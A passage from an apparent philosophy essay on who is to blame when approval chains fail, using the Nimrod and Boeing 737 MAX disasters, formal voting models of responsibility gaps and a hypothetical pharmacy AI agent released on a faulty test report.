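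Danaher later came to view some gaps more favourably. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that it is sometimes better to accept a responsibility gap than to close it. The argument begins from the idea that many moral choices are tragic, because important considerations conflict and something of value goes unprotected whatever a person does. Deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator is an example. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by leaving the decision to somebody else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each of these has a drawback. Leaving the decision to another person, for instance, just moves the burden to them. If a machine decides, perhaps no one has to carry it.

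The argument has some force for those who would otherwise have to choose between the two patients. But someone chooses to release the machine for this task, and someone decides which patients its rules will favour. These people have made the tragic choice in advance and for many patients at once, and it is not clear why their burden should be lighter than a doctor's. If it feels lighter, that may be because they never meet the patients.

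Organisations may also find tragic choices wherever it suits them. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this sort of evasion the most pressing ethical danger of military AI, with commanders using the machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment. If Filler is right, believing in responsibility gaps too readily could help to produce them, by teaching people that they were never really in charge.

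Approvals sometimes involve a tragic choice. Delaying a useful medical system may lead to deaths, and so may releasing it too early. An approver who weighs these risks honestly can make the wrong decision without deserving blame. But Danaher's argument would not excuse what happened in the pharmacy case, because counting the recordings would have taken a few minutes and sacrificed no important value.

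## Blame when many people contribute to one decision

Any of the people in the pharmacy case could have counted the recordings, but none did. This kind of failure can happen without a learning machine. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to assign moral responsibility for it to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands and thought the two usual responses to it distorted the idea of responsibility.

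### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

The simplest response is to blame the most senior person in the chain of authority. Leaders often accept this willingly. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that an official who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the announcement tends to end the search for others at fault. If the approver in the pharmacy case did this, the public would know whom to blame but might never learn why the score sheet was wrong. Blaming the leader can also be unfair, because some leaders could not have prevented what their subordinates did.

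The other response is to blame everyone, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson accepts that people may fine or condemn an organisation, and objects only to stopping there. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. This would rule out some ordinary judgments that Dobel (1988) lists in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a book in which Thompson revised his article. For example, most people think an official who fought a bad policy is less responsible than one who pushed for it, and that those with more power or knowledge are more responsible than those with less.

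### Thompson's excuses

Thompson instead keeps asking whether individuals are responsible. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as they meet two criteria. The causal criterion is that something they did or failed to do was a cause of the outcome. The volitional criterion is that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Together, these roughly correspond to the control and knowledge conditions. He then goes through the excuses that officials give under each criterion.

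A person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission. Thompson calls this test deliberately weak. A great many people can meet it, and meeting it doesn't show that a person was the main cause or is to blame for the whole result.

The most common causal excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In an organisation this is often true, since one employee can usually replace another. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that accepting this excuse would clear everyone, because each replacement could say the same about the next. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose two managers both sign an order that needed only one signature. Neither signature was necessary, but each would have been if the other manager had not signed, so both managers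 are causes.

According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1980 article, the excuse is stronger when the replacement would have done something worse. The example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone more willing. The notes also cover a second causal excuse, "It's not my job," which holds if the person's post really was remote from the events. It is weaker for advisers who say somebody else made the final decision, because they may have strongly influenced it.

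Under the volitional criterion, ignorance does not excuse a person who avoided finding out or was negligent. Thompson argues that it does not excuse executives who should have known that the kind of mistake a subordinate made was probable, even if they could not have foreseen exactly what the subordinate would do. An oil executive who rewards crews for finishing quickly may not know which precaution a particular crew will skip, but should expect crews to skip some.

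Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options, and rarely that anyone forced them. Thompson's model is Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and others can judge the choice once they know what the realistic alternatives were. How the options became so poor also matters. Thompson thinks that Abe Beame, as mayor of New York, was not really to blame for the harsh steps he took in the city's fiscal crisis. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and he deserved a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis.

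Thompson thinks something may still be missing, because the faults of individuals, added together, can look far too small for an oil spill or a financial crash. But it isn't clear that the faults have to match the harm. A driver who looks away from the road for two seconds may kill a family, and that fault also looks too small for the harm, although only one person is involved. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, himself says that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of compensation. If blame doesn't have to add up to the size of the harm, this shortfall doesn't show that someone responsible has been overlooked.

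### Blame that is hard to find and blame that is not there

"It is difficult to identify who is responsible" can mean that someone is responsible but nobody knows who, or that no one is. Thompson's definition covers both. In a 2012 article on climate change, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which the problem of many hands occurs only when a group can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members can. Further investigation would not solve the problem in this sense, because no individual member is responsible.

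One can tell the two apart by imagining an investigator who has every document and gets an honest answer from every witness. If she could then say who was at fault, someone was to blame all along and was only hard to identify. If she still could not, and the group itself is to blame, the case meets the stricter definition.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from the intermediate case of fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the fragmented case, an investigator can name people responsible for particular features but no one responsible for the whole outcome.

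Matthias's responsibility gap differs from Thompson's problem of many hands, although the two can overlap. The gap could arise with one user and one machine. The problem of many hands comes from dividing work among many people. There is often plenty of blame in such cases, but outsiders can't tell who deserves it.

Sometimes it stays unclear who is to blame because the people running an inquiry prefer not to find out. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson criticises the resulting report, in which the commission wrote that information "was not shared" and operations "were not launched". A reader who wanted to prevent the same failures could not tell whose job to change.

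### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from design decisions made around 1969, and later modifications had added to it. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

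The people responsible for the aircraft had a good chance to discover the danger between 2001 and 2005, when they drew up a safety case for the Nimrod that should have covered all its serious hazards. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations divided the work.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". The independent adviser, a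 defence technology company called QinetiQ, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had played no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. He added that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. (The yearly outside check in Anthropic's policy has the same limit.)

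Each organisation could have blamed another. BAE Systems' customer had accepted its work, the ministry's team had hired both the manufacturer and an independent adviser, and QinetiQ had never made its role clear. Almost everyone also assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". Haddon-Cave accepted none of this as an excuse. He criticised all three organisations and named ten individuals, five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, an article in an aviation safety reference work, he asked whether the individuals' conduct fell below what people could reasonably have expected of them at the time, given their rank, roles and responsibilities.

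The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarises the criticisms post by post, and they were not all alike. Haddon-Cave accused the leader of the ministry's team of a fundamental failure of leadership. One of the leader's subordinates had handed the whole project to a civilian safety manager who was too inexperienced to run it. Haddon-Cave thought nobody should have put the safety manager in that position, but still criticised him, most seriously for covering up his mistakes when he realised he had overlooked things. The two most senior people on the list had been successive heads of defence logistics. One had set a target of cutting costs by 20% without enough thought for safety, and the other had pressed on with it. Both could be at fault without knowing anything about a hot pipe, which is Thompson's point about executives and predictable mistakes.

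The Nimrod inquiry is good evidence that a determined investigator can find individuals to blame in a long chain of contributors, but it doesn't prove that every judgment was right. Haddon-Cave knew which of the many hazards had killed people, and hindsight can easily distort a judgment even when the standard is what was reasonable at the time. Public criticism also didn't always have serious consequences. The leader of the ministry's team had been promoted since the safety case and was still serving in the RAF when the review came out.

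### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

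The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Like other aviation regulators, it delegates much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that Boeing's vice president in charge of safety and compliance for commercial aircraft also led this scheme at the company. The arrangement gives the regulator access to people who understand the aircraft, but those people must judge their employer's product. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict of interest among the main factors the committee identified, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment.

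Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 they extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of this before finishing its report, so it agreed to leave MCAS out of it. The pilots' manuals omitted the software too. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group.

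According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the Democratic staff who wrote the House report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, pilots and its own customers on several occasions, although Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The staff also concluded that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

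Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing promised to pay about $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and about $244 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged one individual, the former chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The chief executive lost his job in 2019 and later paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors after the first crash. That claim was separate from the certification.

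The jury had to decide whether one man had committed fraud, beyond reasonable doubt, so people may still have been to blame for the certification despite its verdict. Haddon-Cave asked whether people had done their jobs as well as others could reasonably expect, and far more people can fail that test. A chief engineer who approves software he doesn't fully understand might fail it without having deceived anyone.

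The House investigators had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and still placed much of the blame on the system. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the investigators took as proof that the rules needed repair. They may well be right, but everyone in an approval chain can offer the excuse "I followed the procedure." Thompson would ask who had the authority to change the procedure and had reason to think it was failing.

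Neither disaster involved a learning machine. MCAS was ordinary software that did what its designers had specified, so even on Matthias's view the manufacturer would be responsible for it. In both cases, the safety evidence failed because people left out information or didn't read what they had.

### The pharmacy chain, person by person

The engineer in the running example is clearly a cause. If she had rejected the scoring code, there would have been no false score sheet. She might say that any of her colleagues would have accepted it with two days to go. That may be true, but the same excuse would clear her colleagues too, and she still counts as a cause under Thompson's adjusted test.

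Her ignorance is only a partial excuse. She did not know that the code counted missing recordings as passes, but she did know that she didn't understand the part that dealt with them. The deadline is a better excuse. Following Thompson, one should ask what else she could have done. She could have counted the recordings, asked for another day, or written in the report that she had not fully checked this part of the code. The deadline makes her less blameworthy, but it doesn't clear her, because adding a sentence to the report would have taken almost no time.

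The rest of her team, who reported "no violations in 2,000 trials", can say that scoring was her job. This defence is reasonable if they had divided up the work and had no sign of trouble. It is less reasonable for anyone who knew how little time she had.

The company had a review team to catch mistakes like this one, so the team's role was closely connected to the events. The reviewers' natural excuse is also "It's not my job", if they thought their job was to check the report against the score sheet. If they had asked to watch 100 randomly chosen trials, they would have had about a 95% chance of picking at least one that had no recording. Whether they are to blame depends on their instructions. If their managers had told them to review only the text, much of the fault lies with those managers. If nobody had settled what the review should cover, the reviewers are in the same position as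 QinetiQ and should have asked.

The approver can't claim to have been only an adviser, or that somebody else decided. The only excuse that might work is ignorance. Under Thompson's test, that excuse depends on whether faults of this general kind were likely enough that a competent approver would have looked for them, not on whether anyone could have guessed this particular bug. A short deadline and machine-written test code both make such faults more likely, but the approver may not have known about either.

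The person who set the deadline doesn't appear in the approval chain and may not see their connection to the deaths. But their position is roughly that of the heads of defence logistics in the Nimrod case. If they knew that the test would need new code and allowed too little time to check it, they should have expected somebody to skip part of the checking.

None of these people is responsible for everything that went wrong. The engineer accepted code that she didn't understand, the reviewers confirmed figures without checking how they were produced, and the approver released the agent. This looks like fragmented responsibility. Someone is still to blame, at least if the engineer had a real alternative. But the patients' families would find it very hard to work out who did what, because the evidence is in the company's messages and code.

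### What an AI tool adds

Computers made the problem of many hands worse long before they could write code. In a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that involves computers. The first is many hands, because large teams build software, often out of parts that other teams wrote. The second is the belief that bugs are inevitable, which encourages people to treat each bug as bad luck. The third is that people blame the computer, and listeners accept "it was a computer error" as a full explanation. The fourth is that software companies insist on owning their products while disclaiming liability for the damage those products cause.

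All four could arise in the pharmacy case. The tool's mistake was a bug, and the staff could blame the tool for it. If another company supplied the tool, its terms of use may well disclaim liability. But Nissenbaum was writing about programs that people had written, so a programmer was usually responsible for the "computer error", even if nobody could find out which one.

If a human contractor had written the same scoring code, he would be an obvious person to blame. He could explain what he had been thinking, and if he had been unsure about missing recordings, fear for his reputation might have led him to mention it. The AI tool did the same work, and probably more of it than any one person in the chain. But no one can sensibly blame the tool, for the reasons discussed with Sparrow's aircraft, so the blame that the contractor would have borne falls on no one.

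One might think that this share simply passes to whoever relied on the tool. People who use a faulty calculator for an important sum don't get to blame the calculator, and a contributor that can't be held to account seems to call for more checking than a human one. I think this is mostly right, but

 it works only if the person who inherits the share has the time and skill to do the extra checking. A company that gives one engineer a tool and two days, for work that would have taken a contractor a week, can't fairly expect her to answer for the contractor's mistakes as well as her own. Much of that share belongs to whoever decided to staff the test in this way.

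The tool also makes everyone's excuses more plausible. The engineer can say that it usually writes better code than she does, which may be true and makes her trust in it look reasonable. The review team can say that an AI reviewer was also checking the draft, so more checking seemed unnecessary. The approver can say that two separate reviews agreed, although both relied on the same score sheet. These excuses have the same weakness as "someone else would have done it." Each person relies on a check that another person or a tool was supposed to make, and if that reliance excuses all of them, nobody was obliged to look at the recordings. When the other checker is a person, the blame at least shifts to someone who could deserve it.

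AI tools may make blame easier to locate in one respect. An engineer with a good tool can do work that once took a team, so there are fewer people to investigate, and the company's records will probably show who accepted the code and when. But each remaining person has a better excuse, so an approval chain with fewer people than the Nimrod's could still come closer to the situation that van de Poel and colleagues define.

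## Whether anyone in an approval chain could have prevented the harm

Thompson was right that "someone else would have done it" cannot excuse everyone, but the claim is sometimes true. If two managers can each release a product without the other's consent, neither can prevent the release by refusing. Researchers have built formal models of group decisions to find when such a rule leaves no one responsible. A company can use these models to compare approval rules before adopting one, but not to settle who deserves blame, because they omit motives, deadlines and most of what people know.

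Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call a person responsible for a bad outcome if that person had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If the outcome is bad and no one had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If two or more people had one, there is diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable too, because each person can blame the others or wait for them to step in.

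Suppose people act in a fixed order and each knows the earlier choices. Let *vᵢ* be the choice of person *i*, and let *γ* be the condition that nothing bad happens. When something bad has happened, person *i* is responsible if this formula is true:

∃*vᵢ* ∀*vᵢ₊₁* … ∀*vₙ* *γ*

In words, given what earlier people had done, person *i* could have chosen something that kept the outcome acceptable whatever later people chose.

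Jiang and Naumov base this test on the principle that people are responsible for what they did "only if" they could have done otherwise. They credit the principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 in order to argue against it. "Only if" makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, but does not make it sufficient. The difference matters in one of their own examples, in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, but by then the lorry driver could not have prevented it. The test therefore makes the uncle alone responsible, though few people would blame him. The lorry driver may have been following too closely, but the model does not include that earlier choice.

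### Three approval rules

Suppose a safety team and an approver vote on whether to release a system that would kill patients, and neither knows how the other will vote. Under the first rule, either may release the system alone.

| Either may release | Approver refuses | Approver releases |
|---|---|---|
| Team refuses | No deaths | Deaths |
| Team releases | Deaths | Deaths |

If the team and the approver both vote to release the system, the patients die and no one is responsible. Neither could have guaranteed the patients' safety by refusing, because the other might have released the system anyway.

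Jiang and Naumov describe a real procedure with this structure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves to be innocent, neither alone could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. This is still true when they decide in order, as they do in practice. The board goes first, and its support doesn't guarantee that the prisoner will live, because the governor may still refuse. If the board refuses, the governor can't grant clemency.

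Deciding in a fixed order does close some responsibility gaps. In another example, a dance team of one woman and two men must present a man and a woman wearing the same colour. If all three choose costumes independently and arrive in red, white and blue, none of them could have guaranteed a match. But if the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

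Under the second rule, the company releases the system only if both agree.

| Both must agree | Approver refuses | Approver agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Team refuses | No deaths | No deaths |
| Team agrees | No deaths | Deaths |

Now either of them could have prevented the deaths by refusing, so both are responsible. Anthropic's policy has a rule of this kind for cases where the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report. The responsibility gap is gone, but responsibility is diffused between the two approvers, and changing the order in which they vote cannot remove that diffusion.

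Under the third rule, the approver decides alone and the team only advises.

| Approver decides | Approver refuses | Approver releases |
|---|---|---|
| Team objects | No deaths | Deaths |
| Team supports release | No deaths | Deaths |

Here the approver alone is responsible, even if the team gave terrible advice. This is the neatest result and probably the least fair. An approver who always follows the team's advice has in effect given the team a veto, but the test doesn't account for such habits, because it counts the team as responsible only if the team could have prevented the harm whatever the approver did.

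Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a large procedure for gaps is very hard in general and, as far as anyone knows, harder than checking it for diffusion. This hardly matters for an approval with a few signatories, because someone can write out every combination of votes.

### One person with the final say

The third rule avoids both gaps and diffusion by giving all the power to one person. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) investigate whether a group can avoid diffusion another way when members act in turn and see each other's choices. They call someone a dictator if, from the start, that person can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. They prove that with two people, only a dictatorship avoids diffusion.

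Groups of three or more people can also have what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship, in which the group's choices always lead to a point where one person can decide the outcome either way. Suppose a safety team sends routine systems to a product manager and risky ones to the chief executive, and whoever receives a system decides alone whether to release it. No one is a dictator at the start, but the person who receives the system becomes one, and only that person is responsible for the result.

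In American legislation, by contrast, if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. The president could have signed it, and Congress could have overridden the veto.

In a separate paper, which Jiang and Naumov summarise, Naumov and Tao proved a similar result about gaps. When everyone knows what the others have done, the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. This is consistent with the second approval rule, which has no dictator and left no gap when patients died, because Naumov and Tao's result covers both good and bad outcomes, while Jiang and Naumov's definition covers only the bad one.

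The difference matters when refusing a system can also do harm. Suppose the team refuses a safe system that would have saved lives. Under the second rule, no one is responsible for the lives lost, because the approver could not have released the system alone and the team could not have guaranteed its release by agreeing. Patients waiting for a useful treatment might not accept this gap, even if a company that worries only about dangerous releases would.

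The term "elected dictatorship" makes the arrangement sound worse than it is. Any approver with the power to decide either way is a dictator in this sense, even one who consults widely, explains the decision to a board and can lose the job over a bad one.

### A veto without the information to use it

The results so far assume that everyone knows which outcome each choice would lead to, but an approver often doesn't. Jiang and Naumov report that when people lack information, being an elected dictatorship is no longer the exact condition for having no gaps. The class of procedures without gaps then falls strictly between a narrower and a broader version of that condition, called "epistemic" and "semi-epistemic" elected dictatorships.

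A person may be able to take an action that would work without knowing which action that is. Anyone at a locked safe can open it by dialling the right numbers, but that is little use to someone who doesn't know the combination.

Suppose an approver has a veto but receives the same report of 2,000 passes whether or not the system is safe.

| Veto with a clean report | Approver releases | Approver vetoes |
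|---|---|---|
| System is safe | Patients benefit | Patients lose a useful system |
| System is unsafe | Patients die | No deaths |

An approver who could tell the safe system from the unsafe one would release the first and veto the second. This approver can't, so they have to make the same choice in both cases. Either choice may turn out badly, so they cannot knowingly guarantee a good result.

The approver still meets the strict test for the deaths, because a veto would have guaranteed that no one died. But the approver could have guaranteed this only by rejecting every system that came with a clean report. If one in 20 such systems is unsafe, that policy blocks 19 safe systems for each unsafe one. If no one could reasonably expect an approver to follow that policy, the veto did not give the approver a usable way to prevent the harm.

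In the running example, the approver had the better option of asking for a count of the recordings and refusing to sign if any were missing. Adding this option to the table closes the responsibility gap. (Whether the approver should have known to do this is a separate question.) Companies that give someone a veto therefore also need to give them a way to tell when to use it.

### Contributing to a harm without being able to stop it

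Braham and van Hees use a less demanding test in *Voids or Fragmentation*. On their account, a person who can act autonomously is responsible for an outcome if they contributed causally to it and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute, even if they could not have prevented it.

Under the test from legal theory, an act causally contributes to an outcome if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates this with three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it, so the rescue didn't depend on any one walker. But all three contributed, because each belonged to a pair that could have lifted the trunk, and the other member of that pair couldn't have lifted it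 alone.

This removes the gap in the first approval rule. Each vote was enough by itself, as with Thompson's two managers who both sign an order, so both voters contributed. Either could have avoided contributing by refusing, so both are responsible, even though neither could have guaranteed that the patients would live. By the same reasoning, two snipers who shoot the same victim are both responsible for the death.

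Even Jiang and Naumov accept that one could hold the clemency board and the governor responsible in another sense, since each took an action that guaranteed the execution. That seems closer to how most people would judge the case. If an innocent prisoner died because two officials both refused mercy, it would be strange to excuse either official because the other had also refused.

The weaker test still leaves some voids. For example, if two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places, neither had an option that made missing each other less likely. Braham and van Hees also describe an epistemic void, in which everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what happens. They had earlier argued that such voids are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but now find that argument unconvincing for other kinds of decision. The pharmacy case would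 come close to an epistemic void if everyone had been justified in trusting the score sheet.

More often, the result is fragmented responsibility. Braham and van Hees imagine a hiring committee with three candidates. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks a tied vote in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

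They prove that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because a void could let culpable managers escape blame. But fragmentation requires outsiders to decide how much each feature of the outcome matters, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute that decision. In an approval chain, one person may be responsible for a false figure and another for relying on it, with no obvious way to compare the two.

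Two limits make the theorem less alarming. The proof treats almost any feature of an outcome as relevant, although Braham and van Hees accept that many are not. It also shows only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, and that combination may be unlikely.

### Three reviewers with different doubts

A void can also arise when careful reviewers vote honestly. Suppose a company releases a system only if at least two of three reviewers accept each of three claims in its safety case: that the trials were realistic, that the scoring was correct, and that hospital staff would catch any remaining errors.

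| Reviewer | Realistic trials | Correct scoring | Staff would catch errors | Case as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Doubts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Second | Accepts | Doubts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Third | Accepts | Accepts | Doubts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Suppose three reviewers vote separately on each claim in the case for releasing an AI system. Every claim passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the system, even though each reviewer rejects at least one claim and so thinks the case is unsound. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In Philip Pettit's version, three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device by voting on each consideration separately. The device is installed although all three oppose the sacrifice, and each can truthfully say so. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007),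 Pettit concluded that an organisation can be fit to be held responsible when its members are not.

Longer safety cases may make the problem more likely. If three reviewers each doubt one claim out of three, chosen at random, their doubts all fall on different claims about 22% of the time. With ten claims, this happens 72% of the time. Real doubts are not random, and reviewers who notice the same weak point will vote it down together. Still, dividing a safety case into many small claims makes it more likely that each doubt is held by only one reviewer and outvoted.

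Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit should also have asked whether the members could fairly have been expected to vote against their own beliefs. A reviewer who rejected all three claims would have avoided contributing to the release. All three reviewers are therefore responsible if it is acceptable to vote this way, and none of them is if it isn't. Braham and van Hees are more hesitant to demand such votes from experts chosen for their judgment about facts, and safety reviewers are experts of this kind. A company has good reason not to want reviewers who reject claims they believe.

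Outside a formal model, though, reviewers can usually say honestly that each claim they accepted is true and that the case as a whole fails. The company could ask for this by adding a vote on the conclusion, which in the example would go three to nothing against release. The developers would then have little idea what to fix, because a majority had accepted every claim, but they would at least know that they had to ask the reviewers.

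### A claim that responsibility becomes impossible

The results so far concern particular procedures. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much broader claim, that above a certain level of AI autonomy no one can properly divide responsibility among individuals at all. They require any division to satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: a person or AI system has a share of responsibility only if its actions had a causal effect on the outcome.
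2. Foreseeability bound: no share is larger than the probability that its holder could have given to the outcome, based on what the holder did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where people and AI systems form a feedback loop. In one example, a diagnostic model passes its results to a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what a human would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. They take the lowest product among the AI systems in such loops and call it Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, human and artificial, the threshold is

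1 − 1/*n*

which is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Tibebu and Shemtaga begin their proof by arguing that no one in the loop can assign a probability above 1 − Λ to a harm the loop produces, because part of what the AI systems do is hidden from the others. By the second axiom, no one's share of responsibility can then exceed 1 − Λ, so *n* shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). By the first axiom, nobody outside the loop can take the remainder. But the fourth axiom requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is above the threshold. For a trading system with a loop of three and a Λ of 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one.

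This contradiction is between the second and fourth axioms. The third plays no part in it, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. The conflict can arise without a loop or any AI. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man could have put the chance of this at one in six, so the second axiom limits his share to a sixth. The fourth requires his share to be 1 because he was the only person involved, and no one would conclude that five sixths of the responsibility is missing.

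The conflict therefore comes largely from the axioms themselves. The second uses a forecast to limit responsibility, while the fourth fixes the total amount of responsibility to be divided. They can't both hold when the probabilities that the people involved gave to a harm add up to less than 1, as they do for most serious accidents.

The revolver also undermines the claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold or without a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument for this assumes that the probabilities add up to at least 1. Their experiments on 3,000 simulated systems can't fill the hole, because they calculated the missing responsibility with the formula from the proof. (They present the experiments as a check on the model's consistency, and not as evidence about real systems.)

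The limit on foresight is doubtful too. If Λ were 1, no one in the loop could assign the harm a probability above zero. But someone who knows nothing about the AI except that similar systems fail half the time can still assign a probability of one half to its failure.

In the pharmacy case there is no feedback loop between people and AI, so the theorem does not apply. The axioms still give a strange result. Everyone trusted the score sheet and would have thought the overdoses very unlikely, so the axioms would leave almost all the responsibility unassigned. Someone who had avoided learning about the risk would get an even smaller share, because the second axiom does not account for what a person should have known.

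Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs a causal link to the harm, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. Courts already avoid the problem through joint and several liability, under which each of several wrongdoers can owe the victim full compensation, so their liabilities needn't add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine in support of their fourth axiom, but it seems to count against the idea that responsibility must come in shares of a fixed total.

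### The pharmacy chain under both tests

By the strict test, only the approver in the pharmacy chain was responsible for the deaths. The engineer could have rejected the scoring code, but a colleague might have accepted it, or the company might have released the agent without running the test. The reviewers could have demanded the recordings, but the approver could have signed anyway. The strict test thus leads back to blaming the most senior person, which Thompson regarded as a distortion.

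Even this result depends on which decisions the model includes. The hospital could have prevented these three deaths by declining to buy the agent, whatever the company did. If the model includes the hospital's decision, there are two responsible parties. Braham and van Hees point out that every such analysis begins with a choice about whom to include. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, the Queen of England also failed to water it, but nobody would include her. It is much harder to justify leaving out the manager who set the engineer's deadline.

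By the weaker test, the engineer and the approver both contributed, because she accepted code that led to the false score sheet and the approver relied on that sheet. The reviewers show why increasing a risk can matter even without full control. Suppose the approver would have stopped the release if the reviewers had found a missing recording. By not watching a random sample of 100 trials, the reviewers then raised the chance of a release from about 5% to near certainty. Under the strict test, this increase doesn't count, because watching a sample could not have guaranteed that the release would be stopped.

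Safety work can almost never guarantee that it will prevent harm, so the weaker test is a better guide to responsibility in an approval chain. But it requires judging which alternatives were reasonable, and no formal model supplies that judgment. Braham and van Hees give the example of a driver who surrenders his car to an armed man and so helps him rob a bank. The driver is not responsible for the robbery because no one could reasonably demand that he risk his life to prevent it, whereas the engineer risked only a missed deadline.

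## Whether an approver who did not understand the evidence can be blamed

The approver could have saved the three patients by refusing to sign, but did not know of any reason to refuse. Ignorance often excuses people who cause harm, but not if they are to blame for their ignorance, which philosophers then call culpable. When AI tools write the test code and check the reports, almost everyone signs something they only partly understand, so it is important to know when such ignorance is culpable.

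### Clifford's shipowner

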